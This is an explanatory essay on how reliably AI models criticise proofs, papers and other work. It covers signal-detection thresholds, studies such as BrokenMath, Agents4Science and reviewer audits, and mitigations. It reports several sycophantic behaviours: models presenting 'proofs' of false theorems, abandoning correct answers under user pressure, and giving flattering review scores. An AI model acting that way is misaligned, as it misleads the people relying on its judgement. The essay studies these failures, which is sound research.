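It is harder to tell whether models can form new concepts. In the March interview with Patel, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures people had built, according to 72news.ru's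 *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report. But human mathematicians also build on inherited structures, so this doesn't show that Claude's part was unoriginal.

The state of the proofs is stronger evidence for the second reading. When Alpöge asked Claude to write up the argument, it produced 250,000 pages that he called unreadable. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has already cut the Lean code from 17 million lines to about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original length. This suggests that Claude found a valid proof without noticing how much of it was unnecessary. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, has made his work easier, but he doubts that anyone understands the proof yet. However, bad exposition may be a separate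 weakness from a lack of concepts, and may be easier for developers to fix.

There is now strong evidence that models can find new answers in mathematics. FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automated evaluator, found a cap set of size 512 in dimension eight, larger than any previously known, which refutes the claim that models can only repeat what they have read. The evidence that they choose questions badly is much weaker, because people have mostly chosen the questions for them. A fair test would have a model pose its own problems, publish all of them, including those it failed to solve, and give mathematicians a few years to find out which were worth asking.

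## Do they agree too readily or object too readily?

Unlike the proof checker Lean, a language model can change its verdict depending on the wording of the request, the user's opinion or the explanation that comes with an answer. Models also differ in how readily they object. On the university-level proofs described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 approved most of the flawed proofs but rejected very few sound ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected far more of both. The first model looks too lenient and the second too strict, but both errors can come from the same threshold, the amount of evidence of a fault that a model needs before it objects.

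### Judgement and threshold

Psychologists study decisions like this with signal detection theory. Suppose a critic gives each step of an argument a suspicion score and objects to every step that scores above some threshold. Faulty steps tend to score higher than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more faults and also produces more false objections. To catch more faults without objecting to more sound steps, the critic needs scores that separate the two groups better. Sensitivity measures this separation as the distance between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations.

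Let H be the share of faulty steps that the critic objects to (its recall) and F the share of sound steps that it objects to. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas for sensitivity, d′, and the threshold, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A lower c means the critic objects more readily.

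Suppose a model with a neutral prompt objects to 70% of faulty steps and 20% of sound ones, and with the prompt "find the flaws" it objects to 90% and 50% (all four figures are invented). Its sensitivity is 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.37 with the neutral prompt and 1.282 − 0 = 1.28 with the other. The model finds more faults with the second prompt, but it is no better at telling faulty steps from sound ones. If its sensitivity had stayed at 1.37, it would have caught 91% of the faulty steps while objecting to half of the sound ones. The second prompt mainly lowered the model's threshold for objecting, from 0.16 to −0.64.

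In an argument with 100 steps, ten of them faulty, the neutral prompt would yield seven correct objections and 18 false ones. The prompt "Find the flaws" would yield nine correct and 45 false. Finding two more faults is worth sorting through 27 more false objections for an engineer checking the design of a bridge, but probably not for someone polishing a blog post.

The formula gives a sensitivity of about 1.45 for Opus 4.8, which rejected 38% of flawed proofs and 4% of sound ones. It gives about 1.42 for GPT-5.5 (73% and 21%) and about 1.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (49% and 6%). Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were therefore about equally good at telling flawed proofs from sound ones, and GPT-5.5 caught more flawed proofs mainly because it objected more readily. The sensitivities are approximate because the formula assumes that the scores of flawed and sound proofs are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal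 Detectors* (2026) describes a version for cases where they aren't, but it requires more data than a yes or no for each proof.

### Where the readiness to agree comes from

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that developers train models on human ratings, and people like to be agreed with. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. It also found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer human raters picked.

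Even a mild preference for flattery could have a large effect. Suppose raters choose a flattering review over an equally good critical one 60% of the time. Under the reward formula given earlier, the flattering review would score about 0.41 higher (ln(0.6/0.4)). A model trained towards high scores may learn to flatter far more than 60% of the time.

Newer work suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The models learned first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and were then trained on preferences. After the imitation stage, each model's sycophancy score on each of three tests was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons,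 by 4.2 percentage points on average.

One of the models, SmolLM3, agreed with users' stated opinions 71% of the time after the first stage of training and 92% after learning from examples, and it stayed at 92% after preference training. On a test in which users disputed correct answers, its score for giving in fell over the same three stages, from 66% to 53% to 48%. The same training can therefore make a model more likely to agree with users' opinions but less likely to abandon correct answers.

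This doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause of excessive agreement. The three models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and companies may train their commercial models much more heavily on preferences. Ratings could also have influenced the three models indirectly, if older chat models trained on ratings wrote some of the example answers. Still, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found only an inconsistent preference for agreement in three large collections of ratings. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

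### False theorems presented for proof

A mathematician who asks a model to prove a false statement needs it to object, even though the request assumes the statement is true. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tests this with altered versions of 504 problems from 2025 competitions. GPT-5 mini made each problem false but plausible, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and refined the results. One original problem asks for every function f, defined on the integers from 10¹⁰⁰ upwards and taking integer values, such that f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). The only solution is the function that is always 0, but the altered version asks for a proof that some other function also works.

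GPT-5 had the lowest failure rate of the ten models, presenting a "proof" of the false statement 29% of the time. The rate was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 43.4% for Grok 4 and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Since GPT-5 solved only 58% of the original problems, some of its failures may have been mathematical mistakes rather than deference to the user. This is supported by its results on the problems that required a proof, where it accepted the false version of 48% of those it couldn't solve and 22% of those it could.

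The 22% is the better measure of sycophancy, because in those cases the model could do the relevant mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse, accepting 57% of the false versions of problems it could solve. When the researchers told it to check each statement before trying to prove it, it moved from last place to among the best of the ten models. This suggests that it could already detect many of the faults. But most of the improvement came from answers that proved the correct theorem without telling the user that the given statement was false.

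The models in this test are more than a year old. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harder successor, BrokenArXiv, which alters statements from the abstracts of research papers. In both tests, a model that called every theorem false would get a perfect score for resisting false statements. Petrov and colleagues guard against this by also reporting how many of the original problems each model solves.

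### When the user disagrees

Authors often dispute a model's objections. If the model then withdraws an objection, the author needs to know whether it did so because the reply was good or only because the author disagreed.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) kept the argument the same and changed how it was presented. They took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's answer, either as a rebuttal from the user or side by side with its own, where it had to pick the more accurate one. Models accepted the rival answer more often as a user's rebuttal than in the side-by-side comparison. They were also more likely to give way when the rebuttal included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. Casual remarks such as "The answer should be C" swayed them more than formal critiques did.

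These were models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven newer ones on 240 short stories, asking whether what the narrator did was wrong. After the model answered, one line from the user either stated the opposite view or questioned the answer without offering another. The researchers then asked for the verdict again and compared the results with otherwise identical conversations without that line. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, four of the models changed their verdict because of the user's line.

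| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Neither kind of pressure moved Claude Opus 5. Across ten of the models, the effect of one kind of pressure on a model barely predicted the effect of the other, so a single sycophancy score could be misleading. An author who says "I think that step is fine" may need to worry about different models than one who asks "Are you certain?"

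Pressure had the most effect where the model was already unsure. Huang and Zhang asked each model about each story 21 times beforehand. Pressure changed the model's verdict nearly 40 percentage points more often, on average, when those answers had been divided than when all 21 had agreed. For Sonnet 5, the effect of the stated opinion was 92 points on the ten stories where it was least certain and 17.5 points where it had always given the same answer. A moved threshold would produce this pattern, since a small shift changes the verdicts on borderline cases and leaves most of the clear ones alone. This is a problem for authors, who most need an independent opinion on borderline cases.

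The stories have no agreed answers, so changing a verdict wasn't necessarily a mistake. Most of the models also answered without showing their reasoning, and showing it might have made them steadier. On arithmetic questions, which have clear right answers, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

Challenging a model's answers can do more harm than good. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models gave up 42% and 43% of their correct answers when challenged, but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. Part of that difference is expected, since there are several wrong answers to switch to and only one correct one.

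### Whose work it is said to be

Human reviewers tend to favour authors from famous institutions, and earlier studies found the same bias in models. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no sign of it in two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The models reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, with the authors' names removed or with affiliations to either highly ranked institutions or invented minor ones. Qwen's average score was 7.43 out of 10 without names, 7.44 with the highly ranked institutions and 7.38 with the invented ones. The affiliations also made no clear difference to how many planted errors the models found.

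That is reassuring about institutional bias, but both models missed most of the errors in every version. Also, most people who ask for criticism submit their own work rather than a famous stranger's paper, and the model can often detect this. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier research in which models deferred more to a claim in the first person, such as "I believe", than to a claim attributed to someone else.

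Attributing a text to the model itself had mixed effects. Petrov and colleagues edited conversations so that the model appeared to have invented one of their false theorems, then asked it to prove the theorem. Models accepted the false theorems more often than when a user supplied them, with increases of up to 15.6%. But *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) used drafts that two models really had written, and found that the models accepted good corrections to their own drafts exactly as often as other models did (84%). With only 27 drafts, that test could have missed a difference of up to about 14 points in either direction, but a larger test with four models also found no clear preference. Correcting a draft that breaks an explicit instruction is also easier than noticing that a theorem is false.

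### Generous scores

In October 2025, James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues held Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems were the main authors and the first reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models scored 253 papers from 1 to 6 using the same instructions. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. A human expert also scored each of the 79 papers the models had rated highest. Gemini's scores differed from the human ones by 2.73 points on average, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5 and 1.09 for Claude.

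Gemini's review of one paper called it "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that the authors had left some experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable results. In an interview with Stanford HAI, *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), Zou said that AI reviewers are strongest on inconsistencies that anyone can check, and that some of their subjective assessments "can even border on sycophancy".

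A larger study in *New Biotechnology* also found that models were lenient. Li, Zhao and Sun had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Plus review 763 preprints, 398 of which had public human reviews. The models made substantial comments, especially on experimental design and statistics, but were more lenient overall than the human reviewers. On grant proposals, the models' ratings clustered between 3.2 and 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the human average was 2.5. This part of the study used only 12 proposals, all supplied by the researchers themselves.

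Giving good and bad papers the same score is a more serious problem than leniency alone, because an editor could correct scores that were always two points too high by subtracting two. In Alharbi's study, human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10, borderline ones 5.4 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. When the two models read the text without the figures, their averages for all three groups were between 7.0 and 7.2, so no adjustment could turn those averages into useful advice about which papers to accept.

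According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT-5's scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by 0.87 points on average, about half the difference in the human scores. Llama and Qwen models gave accepted and rejected papers almost the same scores.

GPT-5 gave low scores at Agents4Science, so not every AI reviewer is generous. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), the reviewing tool built into The AI Scientist rejected nine of ten papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted. Models given the same instructions at Agents4Science produced very different average scores, so a model's score is hard to interpret until someone has compared its scores with human ones on similar papers.

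AI reviewers can give generous scores and still make too much of minor issues, a common complaint in the AAAI survey and among the experts in Kim's study. Listing an objection and choosing a score are separate decisions, so a model asked for weaknesses may find some in an excellent paper, then give a poor paper 7 out of 10. Replacing human reviewers with models, as King and Worthington suggest, would remove the praise that people give to please a colleague, but Gemini's "technically flawless" shows that flattery can have other causes.

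### When there is nothing to find

A critic that objects to everything does well on a test that contains only flawed texts. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, acknowledges that its method doesn't measure false objections. *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes a benchmark of 200 mathematics preprints with 717 known faults, or about 3.6 per paper. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 faults per paper, and the other models reported between 2 and 7. If each report concerned a different fault, at least 11 of Astra's 15 were not in the answer key. Some of those were probably real but unrecorded faults, but the scoring did not penalize the rest.

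Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested whether AI reviewers agree too readily and whether they object too readily. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, planted 357 errors in copies of them, and submitted both the altered copies and the originals for review. Because the originals may have had faults of their own, other models and some calculation software checked whether each objection to them was clearly false. The researchers ran each reviewer once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions.

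| Model and field | Planted errors found, short request | Planted errors found, long instructions | Objections clearly false, short request | Objections clearly false, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 37% | 53% | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 61% | 61% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 64% | 81% | 9.2% | 13.0% |

Claude's results partly resemble the invented example, with more errors found and a larger share of false objections, but GPT-5.5's don't. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 found more of the planted errors while making fewer clearly false objections (9 instead of 12). The share of false objections rose only because it made far fewer objections in total (69 instead of 131). Detailed instructions can therefore improve a critic's judgement as well as change how readily it objects.

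The count of false objections is probably too low, because the researchers had a model discard any that were tentative or open to interpretation before judging the rest. That would have removed many objections like the one about CERN, which was accurate but irrelevant.

Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematical objections were clearly false in the astrophysics papers and 67% in the machine learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. The researchers checked the mathematical objections with the mathematics module of their own reviewing system, so mistakes in that module could have affected the figures. An author would still be wise to rework an equation by hand before changing it in response to a model's objection.

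Details that should count in an answer's favor can make a model more likely to object to it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check whether restaurant recommendations met a customer's requirements, such as good food at a low price. Half of the recommendations were correct, and the models were always shown the evidence against the others. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others came with accounts, at increasing levels of detail, of how an assistant had supposedly checked each requirement.

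The models rejected nearly all of the bad recommendations whatever the explanation. But as the explanations grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most affected model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Many false objections arose because the model couldn't tell which restaurant a customer's comment was about. Labelling the comments removed that complaint, but some models still rejected correct recommendations more often when the explanation was longer, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed.

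Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the explanations lowered the models' threshold for objecting but didn't impair their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. The data can't fully establish this, because the models caught almost every bad recommendation from the start. They had no room to catch more, so a lower threshold and worse judgement would both show up as extra false objections. In either case, the most affected model's rejection of a recommendation with a detailed explanation was almost no evidence that the recommendation was bad, since the model rejected 96% of the correct ones too.

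## Why are their reviews long and repetitive, and what does that cost?

GPT-5 lists nearly twice as many weaknesses in a paper as a human reviewer does. *PRAIB* (2026) compared model reviews with human ones from OpenReview, the website that ICLR and many other conferences use for reviewing. GPT-5 averaged 10.2 weaknesses per review, compared with 5.6 for human reviewers. It also wrote about 50% more characters per weakness, so its lists were 2.7 times as long. But DeepSeek averaged only 4.3 weaknesses, and its lists were about a third shorter than the human ones.

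### How training came to reward length

The usual explanation is that people who rate answers tend to prefer the longer one, even when the extra text adds nothing. Training on their choices then rewards length, much as it can reward flattery. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that training models with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from a normal reward model.

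Developers also use language models as judges to compare versions of a model, and these judges can reward length a second time. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) summarises research from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 favoured longer answers over shorter ones of similar quality. In one experiment, it tended to choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one.

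AlpacaEval, a popular test at the time, used a language model to judge a model's answers against those of a fixed rival, and developers could raise their score by making answers longer. The length-controlled version from 2024 fits a formula to the judge's choices, with one term for the difference in length, and then sets that term to zero. Suppose the chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−(q + l)), where l is the length term and q covers everything else. If q is 0.2 and l is 0.6, the model wins 69% of comparisons. With l set to 0, it wins 55%. This correction brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers.

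Preferring longer answers isn't always a mistake. Borisov and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis which argued that longer answers are preferred mainly because they contain more information. A review with ten correct objections is better than one with five, provided the extra five matter.

People don't always prefer longer answers. Borisov and colleagues cite evidence that people often want short answers to simple questions, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found many cases in which human raters chose the concise answer and GPT-4o chose the long one. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken answers, and every model leaned towards the longer of two answers that people had rated equally good.

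### Do current judges still prefer longer answers?

Recent measurements of whether models favor longer answers conflict, even for the same models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) had 21 models choose between pairs of answers and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every model, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) took 50 answers and expanded each to about 2.8 times its length without improving it, so a fair judge would declare a tie. Its score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

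| Judge | Correlation between length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Soumik's test is the better measure of bias, because only the padding differs within each pair. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length. A correlation of almost exactly zero is also hard to interpret, because if longer answers are often more complete, even a fair judge should favour them slightly. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising, since they used a single set of instructions and switched off the models' built-in reasoning. But Soumik's sample is small, and the negative scores for GPT-4o and Claude could be due to chance.

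Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's experiments. When the content was the same, four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown, the code that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. A model trained to score well with such judges would learn to divide a review into many bullet points, which can make a few objections look like a thorough report.

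Reward models affect training more directly than judges do, and some of the newer ones have the opposite bias, favoring concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models could pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem. One built on DeBERTa, an older type of language model, succeeded 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise, including one that scored 81% on concise solutions and 56% on verbose ones.

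The usual explanation therefore fits the models of 2023 better than those of 2026, though we can't check the private reward models behind commercial systems. Borisov and colleagues measured how much 76 models wrote when a short answer was enough, as with "Who wrote 1984?" GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy. Its typical answer was 23 characters longer than necessary, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2. Newer models tended to write more, but release date accounted for only about 4% of the variation (a correlation of 0.21 across 57 models).

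Uncertainty may also make the reviews longer. Borisov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models tended to give wordy answers when they were less certain, and those answers were often less accurate. A model that can't tell which of a paper's possible faults are serious might list them all.

### One objection in several places

Suppose a model reviews the earlier report that credits a tutoring scheme with a rise in pupils' marks. The model might object that there is no comparison group, that the report doesn't rule out other causes, and that its conclusion is too strong. Comparing the pupils with others who had no tutoring would deal with all three objections, but the author has to read them all to discover this. Review forms may encourage such repetition, because a reviewer can list a weakness and then ask about it again under "questions".

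In the study of *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues found that 13.5% of the pairs of objections within an AI review made the same criticism, compared with 6.0% within a human review. But the human reviews were about twice as long, so they contained many more pairs. At those rates, an AI review with four objections has about one repeated pair (0.135 × 6), and a human review with nine has about two (0.06 × 36). The AI reviewers also had less opportunity to repeat themselves because they could make at most five objections.

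Repetition can also be a malfunction. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* reports that 5 of 31 reviews of *Nature Communications* papers by a Llama model ended in a run of short, unsupported compliments. The longest run had 64. This kind of repetition is easy to spot and wastes little of the reader's time, unlike three differently worded versions of a serious objection.

### Objections that return after an answer

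A model that reads a new draft in a fresh conversation, without the earlier exchange, may repeat an objection the author has already answered. For example, a model might object that a survey of 200 nurses is too small, and the author might reply with a calculation showing that 200 is enough. If the model raises the objection again, it is false if the author has added the calculation to the paper, but still reasonable if the calculation appears only in the chat, because other readers will have the same doubt.

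Suppose a model has a 40% chance of raising a particular false objection each time it reads a paper. An author who submits six drafts will see that objection two or three times on average. The repetition can make the model's mistake look like a point that the author keeps failing to address. Continuing the original conversation avoids some of this repetition, but some models will then drop an objection merely because the user disagrees.

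### What agreement between models is worth

When three reviewers independently make the same objection, an author has good reason to take it seriously. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a step in a paper is faulty, and each reviewer would object 60% of the time if it were faulty and 10% of the time if it were sound. If one reviewer objects, the chance that the step is faulty rises to 60%. If three independent reviewers object, it rises to 98%, because all three would object to a sound step only one time in a thousand (0.1³).

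Suppose the three reviewers are models that act as one reviewer half the time and judge independently the other half. If the step is faulty, all three object 41% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6³). If it is sound, all three object 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1³). Their agreement raises the chance of a fault to only 67%, barely more than a single reviewer's objection would, because nearly all their unanimous false objections occur when they act as one.

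These figures are invented, but models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In another collection of 349 models, the rates were 42% and 13%.

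Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. Using a second company's model therefore helps less than one might expect, especially if both models are accurate.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting and people might converge on them too. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models that agree on the right answer would also count as sharing an error, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes. Multiple-choice questions also give models only a few ways to be wrong, far fewer than the objections a reviewer could raise.

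In the *Nature*-family study, different AI reviewers repeated one another much more than human reviewers did, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found less diversity among AI reviews than among human ones. Models also tend to criticise the same things. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models criticised papers especially often for not comparing their methods well enough with existing ones in experiments, while human reviewers focused more on computing costs. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that several models devoted more of their criticism to reproducibility than people did, and that nearly all devoted less to clarity.

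Reviewers can ask for more comparisons in almost any machine-learning paper, so an author learns very little when three models all do so. The author learns more if all three find the same wrong sign in an equation, because a model is unlikely to make that objection by habit. Kim and colleagues suggest, more favourably, that the reviews overlap because each model independently identifies the paper's main problems. That is probably true of some shared objections, but agreement alone doesn't show which ones.

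### What editors and authors have seen

Tom's Hardware Italia reports that dozens of academics complained online about ICLR 2026 reviews that were long and vague, cited papers that didn't exist or requested unusual statistical analyses. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, received very wordy reviews full of bullet points and offered a reward to anyone who would check all the conference's reviews for AI-written text. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting such text, took up the offer. It classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as entirely AI-written and found signs of AI use in more than half.

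False alarms probably don't explain much of the 21%. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, cite an independent test in which Pangram's detector wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in a thousand. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than 76 of the 75,800 reviews. But the detector may do worse on conference reviews than on the texts in that test. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) warns that detectors can misclassify text associated with some language backgrounds, fields and templates.

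A more basic limit is that the software classifies wording, so it can't show who thought of the objections. *Twice-Told Critiques* notes that detectors flag some reviews in which a model only polished a person's text. A reviewer could also take every objection from a model, reword them, and avoid detection. The paper found that reviews had come to overlap more in content, even among those its detector didn't flag. That might reflect hidden AI use, but the study can't establish the cause.

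Gartenberg and colleagues, who edit the management journal *Organization Science*, examined 10,389 of its reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. By the end of that period, more than 30% of reviews showed some AI use. The editors compared reviews of the same paper and adjusted for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI writing were much harder to read by a standard formula, which penalises long words and sentences. They also contained more words connected with theory and fewer connected with data.

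However, they weren't noticeably longer. The editors estimated that a fully AI-written review would have 27 more words than a human one, on an average of about 1,120. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from about 70 fewer to 120 more. Reviews at *Organization Science* are already long by the standards of computer science conferences. GPT-5's lists of weaknesses in *PRAIB* were long for a conference, and they averaged 2,604 characters, or roughly 400 words.

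The editors found little evidence that AI-written reviews changed which papers the journal rejected, and suggested that editors were probably ignoring those reviews. In *AI is flooding peer review*, Cohen quotes Gartenberg as saying that editors do read them but "they're not informing the editor's ultimate recommendation". The data are also compatible with a sizeable effect, since the chance of rejection could have been as much as 17 percentage points higher with fully AI-written reviews, or 8 points lower. Cohen adds that much of the AI text probably came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

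Repetition between reviewers can deprive an editor of a second opinion, as a case reported in November 2026 shows. The Italian epidemiologist Giovanni Tripepi and the nephrologist Maria Fusaro sent a paper to an international journal and received two identical reviews, according to TecnoAndroid. Tripepi concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI and complained to the publisher that reviews must be independent. The editor agreed to disregard both reviews and find new reviewers. Tripepi took this as an admission that AI had written them, though one person could also have submitted the same text twice.

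### When a longer list is worth reading

Suppose a model makes five objections, and four of them (80%) are valid. The author asks for more and receives another fifteen, of which only 30% are valid. On average, these add 4.5 valid objections and 10.5 false ones. If each objection takes ten minutes to examine, the first list takes 50 minutes, or 12.5 per valid objection, and the second takes 150 minutes, or about 33 per valid objection.

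The second list is worth reading if finding another valid objection saves the author more than 33 minutes on average. It might well do so just before submission to a journal, since a fault that leads to rejection can delay the paper by months. It almost certainly would for the plan of a clinical trial about to enrol patients. For an early draft, the author would do better to address the four valid objections first, because the revision may remove the passages that the other fifteen concern.

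The calculation assumes that all fifteen objections are new. If five of them only reword the first list and the other ten are still 30% correct, the author gets three new valid objections in the same 150 minutes, or one every 50 minutes. The calculation also assumes that false objections are as quick to examine as valid ones. If each false one takes 20 minutes, because the author has to look up the normal practice in a field to reject it, examining fifteen new objections takes 255 minutes.

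The extra objections may be more accurate than in this example but still not very important. In the tests on PeerReview Bench described earlier, a tool that ran Claude Opus 4.7 with no limit on objections made about 14 more per paper than the same model limited to five. If the longer reviews had contained everything in the shorter ones, about 54% of the additional objections would have been good. Yet recall barely rose, so very few of them matched the human reviewers' best objections.

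An author who asked for the list can stop reading once the objections become trivial, but one whose paper is under review at a journal usually has to answer every point, however little work the reviewer did. Tripepi says that a reviewer using a chatbot needs only a few minutes, while replying to a review used to take his group two or three days and now takes longer. His group also had to add formulas and equations to a paper about a clinical score, which he says only made it harder for doctors to read.

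## Which ways of asking and training make their criticism more reliable?

The simplest way to shorten an overlong review is to ask for fewer objections. A limit of five should make the model leave out its least important points, but this helps only if the model can identify them accurately.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and plant five errors in each. (This is not the Song who defined the generation-verification gap.) Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models then reviewed the pieces and labelled each objection by severity. GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models labelled 70% of their correct objections as major or critical, but also 55% of their false ones.

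If 30% of a model's objections are correct, roughly the rate in this experiment, an author who read only those labeled major or critical would find 35% of them correct and would miss three in ten of the correct objections. Claude's labels were more informative. Starting from the same 30%, an author who used them this way would find 45% of the objections correct, but would miss nearly half of the correct ones. A program counted every objection that didn't match a planted error as false, so some of the objections it counted as false may have identified real faults.

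Claude Opus 4.7 had higher precision on PeerReview Bench with a limit of five, but the limit may not be the only reason, because the limited and unlimited versions ran in different reviewing tools.

### Quotations and tools

A critic that has to quote the passage it objects to is less likely to criticise something the paper doesn't say. A simple program can also check whether the quoted words appear in the paper. In an example from Kim and colleagues, an AI reviewer of a paper on simulating molecules objected that the authors' program could fail when two of the states it had learned from were nearly identical. The reviewer quoted the paper's description of the calculation, the line of code that performs it and a warning in the software manual. It had also run the calculation on such a case and got an error. An author can check each of these points quickly.

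Quotations help less with omissions, because no single passage shows that something is missing. Claude quoted the air pollution paper in its false objection but overlooked a correction elsewhere in the text. A strict rule about quotations can also suppress useful comments. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that commented on human reviews of conference papers. The system could tell reviewers that they had misread a paper only if it was certain and could quote the passage that proved it. It rarely made such comments, and the team thinks this was largely because of the rule.

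Tools such as web search can also prevent some factual mistakes. Among 1,995 false objections from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models, Song counted 136 claiming that a feature or tool mentioned in the text didn't exist, probably because it was missing from the reviewing model's training data. A quick search would settle many such cases. Search is less useful for matters of judgement, and it did little to help models judge the novelty of research ideas.

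The comparison between AI and human reviewers of *Nature*-family papers doesn't show how much quotations and tools contribute, because all three AI reviewers used both. A direct test would give the same model the same papers with and without each of them.

### Leaving out the author's name and hopes

Removing the author's name takes seconds and prevents any bias based on it. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) found that randomly varying the author details on economics papers changed how models rated them, and it advises editors to remove all identifying information. According to *Prestige over merit* (2025), models have favoured economics papers by men, by well-known economists and by authors at elite institutions. Alharbi found no effect of institution in two open models, so the benefit of removing author details probably depends on the model and the field. Most of these experiments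 used invented authors, and *Justice in Judgment* (2025) acknowledges that such profiles may not capture the full complexity of real cases.

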